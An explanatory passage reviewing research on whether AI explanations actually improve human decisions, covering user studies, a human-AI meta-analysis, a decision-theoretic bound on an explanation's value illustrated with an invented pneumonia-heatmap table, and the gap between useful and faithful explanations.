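Two studies from 2020 tested whether people's ratings of explanations predict how well they perform with those explanations. In *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues had people judge the fat content of meals with help from an AI system. Participants' trust and preferences did not predict how well they did on the task. Results from a simpler test, in which people predicted the system's answer from its explanation, also did not predict which explanations would help with real decisions.

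Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* tested whether five explanation methods, including LIME, improved simulatability, which is people's ability to predict a model's outputs. It compared people's predictions before and after they saw explanations, using text and tabular data. It found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases, and people's ratings did not predict how much an explanation would help them. Both studies used older models and explanation methods, but neither result depends on the explanations being badly written or hard to follow.

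*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested more recent explanations, which language models wrote to teach people a strategy for finding faults. Participants saw a diagram of an electrical circuit with one faulty part and chose which point to test first. The best test splits the possible fault locations as evenly as possible. With eight possible locations, a test that splits them four and four gives one bit of information, while one that separates a single location from the other seven gives only 0.54 bits. The researchers scored each choice by the information it gave, relative to the best available test.

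A logic-based learning system learned the strategy as a set of short programs. Language models then interpreted the programs and wrote explanations in plain English. Three language models scored the explanations for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. They gave these explanations higher scores than ones a language model had written without the programs, and higher scores than hand-written templates from earlier teaching studies.

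Human experts then chose the final explanations from the top quarter. This step was necessary because, for one of the three lessons, the judges had given high scores to other explanations that ignored the structure of the circuit and would have taught people the wrong strategy.

The researchers recruited 150 people and analysed the results of 144. Of these, 40 learned only from examples and feedback, 62 also received the generated explanations, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. All then took tests on circuits, on a similar problem with blocked water pipes, and on searching an ordered list. The groups' scores did not differ significantly on any of the three tests. The generated explanations therefore gave no detectable advantage over learning from examples and feedback alone, despite their high ratings.

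The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the expert-written explanations did not help significantly overall either. But among the 56 people who did well on their first test question, those with the expert-written explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than both other groups. Ai and colleagues suggest the experts' texts worked better for these people because they were brief and focused on the main rule, while the generated ones were longer and more elaborate. This analysis was exploratory, and a single question is a rough way to identify strong learners.

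The ratings in this study came from language models, so the study is not direct evidence about human experts' ratings. The explanations also taught a strategy instead of explaining a model's decision. The design is still a good example for developers because it compared people who had explanations with people who had the same practice and feedback without them. Self-ratings of cognitive load could not have replaced this comparison.

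### Evidence from many experiments

Single experiments can mislead, so a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments, is a useful check. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 effect sizes from 106 experimental studies. An effect size expresses the difference between two conditions in standard deviations, and one study can contribute several, for example by testing three types of explanation against the same control group. Counting each effect size as a separate study would therefore overstate the amount of independent evidence more than threefold.

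On average, people working with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, while results were more promising in tasks that involved creating content. People and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

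People with AI generally did better than people without it, so this average does not mean that AI assistance was useless. They would often have done better still by accepting every output, like the doctor in the example who accepted 70 per cent of the advice and did worse than the model. The result on explanations comes from comparing studies that differed in much more than their explanations. An experiment that randomly assigns people to see the same outputs with or without explanations gives stronger evidence about a particular system. The included studies also predate current models.

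### The value of an explanation for a decision

Before running such an experiment, a developer can calculate whether an explanation could improve decisions. *Explanations are a means to an end* (Hullman, Guo and Ustun, 2025) proposes a measure based on decision theory. The developer specifies the decision, what each outcome is worth and what the user already knows. The explanation's value is the largest improvement it could give an ideal decision-maker.

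Suppose that a model flags 100 X-rays for pneumonia and is right about 60 of them. A doctor must decide whether to treat each patient, and every correct decision is worth one point. The heatmap highlights either the lungs or something else, in these invented proportions:

| Heatmap highlights | Flag is right | Flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 48 | 20 |
| Something else | 12 | 20 |

Without the heatmap, the best policy is to treat all 100 patients, which gives 60 correct decisions. With it, the best policy is to treat only the 68 patients whose heatmaps highlight the lungs. This gives 48 correct decisions to treat and 20 correct decisions not to, for a total of 68. The heatmap can therefore add at most 8 correct decisions per 100 patients. If real doctors got 63 right with the heatmap, they would have gained 3 of the possible 8.

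A significant difference in plausibility between right and wrong predictions does not establish that an explanation can improve decisions. If the heatmap highlighted the lungs for 28 of the wrong flags instead of 20, then 80 per cent of right flags and 70 per cent of wrong flags would have plausible heatmaps. But only half of the 24 patients with implausible heatmaps would be wrongly flagged, so not treating those 24 would be no better than treating everyone.

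The heatmap's value also depends on the consequences of each error. If failing to treat pneumonia were much worse than treating a healthy patient, the best policy might be to treat everyone regardless of the heatmap, and the heatmap would then have no value for this decision.

A heatmap's value depends just as much on what the user already knows. If the model's displayed confidence already identified the same wrong flags, the heatmap would add nothing. Chapagai and colleagues similarly found no benefit from adding concentration to confidence. Someone who could extract everything relevant from the X-ray and the model would never need a heatmap, because software calculates it from those two things. Real users can still benefit because they have limited time and attention.

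The calculation gives an upper limit on how much an explanation can improve decisions, but it does not predict what people will do. Doctors may misread a heatmap or trust it too much, and so make worse decisions than they would without it. But if the upper limit is close to zero, the developer can skip the user study, even if experts have rated the explanation highly.

### A useful explanation that misreports the model

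Better decisions do not show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with their invented heatmap, which highlights random words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. A doctor in the 1,000-case example who accepted only the outputs with highlighted words would accept all 900 correct outputs and decide the other 100 cases alone. The doctor would reach 98 per cent accuracy, an improvement few real explanations could match.

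Yet the highlighting is random, so it would usually fail an erasure test. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that when users perform better, this shows only that an explanation's plausibility correlates with the model's correctness. This correlation can help users whether or not the explanation reflects how the model works.

The example is extreme because the system would need a way to detect the model's errors, and it could then report them directly. In a milder version, a language model that writes explanations might produce vaguer text when the original model's confidence is low, and users might learn to distrust vague explanations. Their decisions would improve because they could infer the model's confidence from the writing style, even if the stated reasons were wrong. A developer could check for this by giving another group of users the confidence score without the explanation. If that group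 did equally well, the stated reasons would have added nothing to the first group's decisions.

Whether unfaithful reasons matter depends on what people do with them. A signal that reliably accompanies errors may be enough for a doctor who only needs to know when to seek a second opinion. But if the model did not use the stated reason, a rejected loan applicant who tries to address it will waste the effort, and an engineer who retrains the model to correct it will not fix the actual fault.
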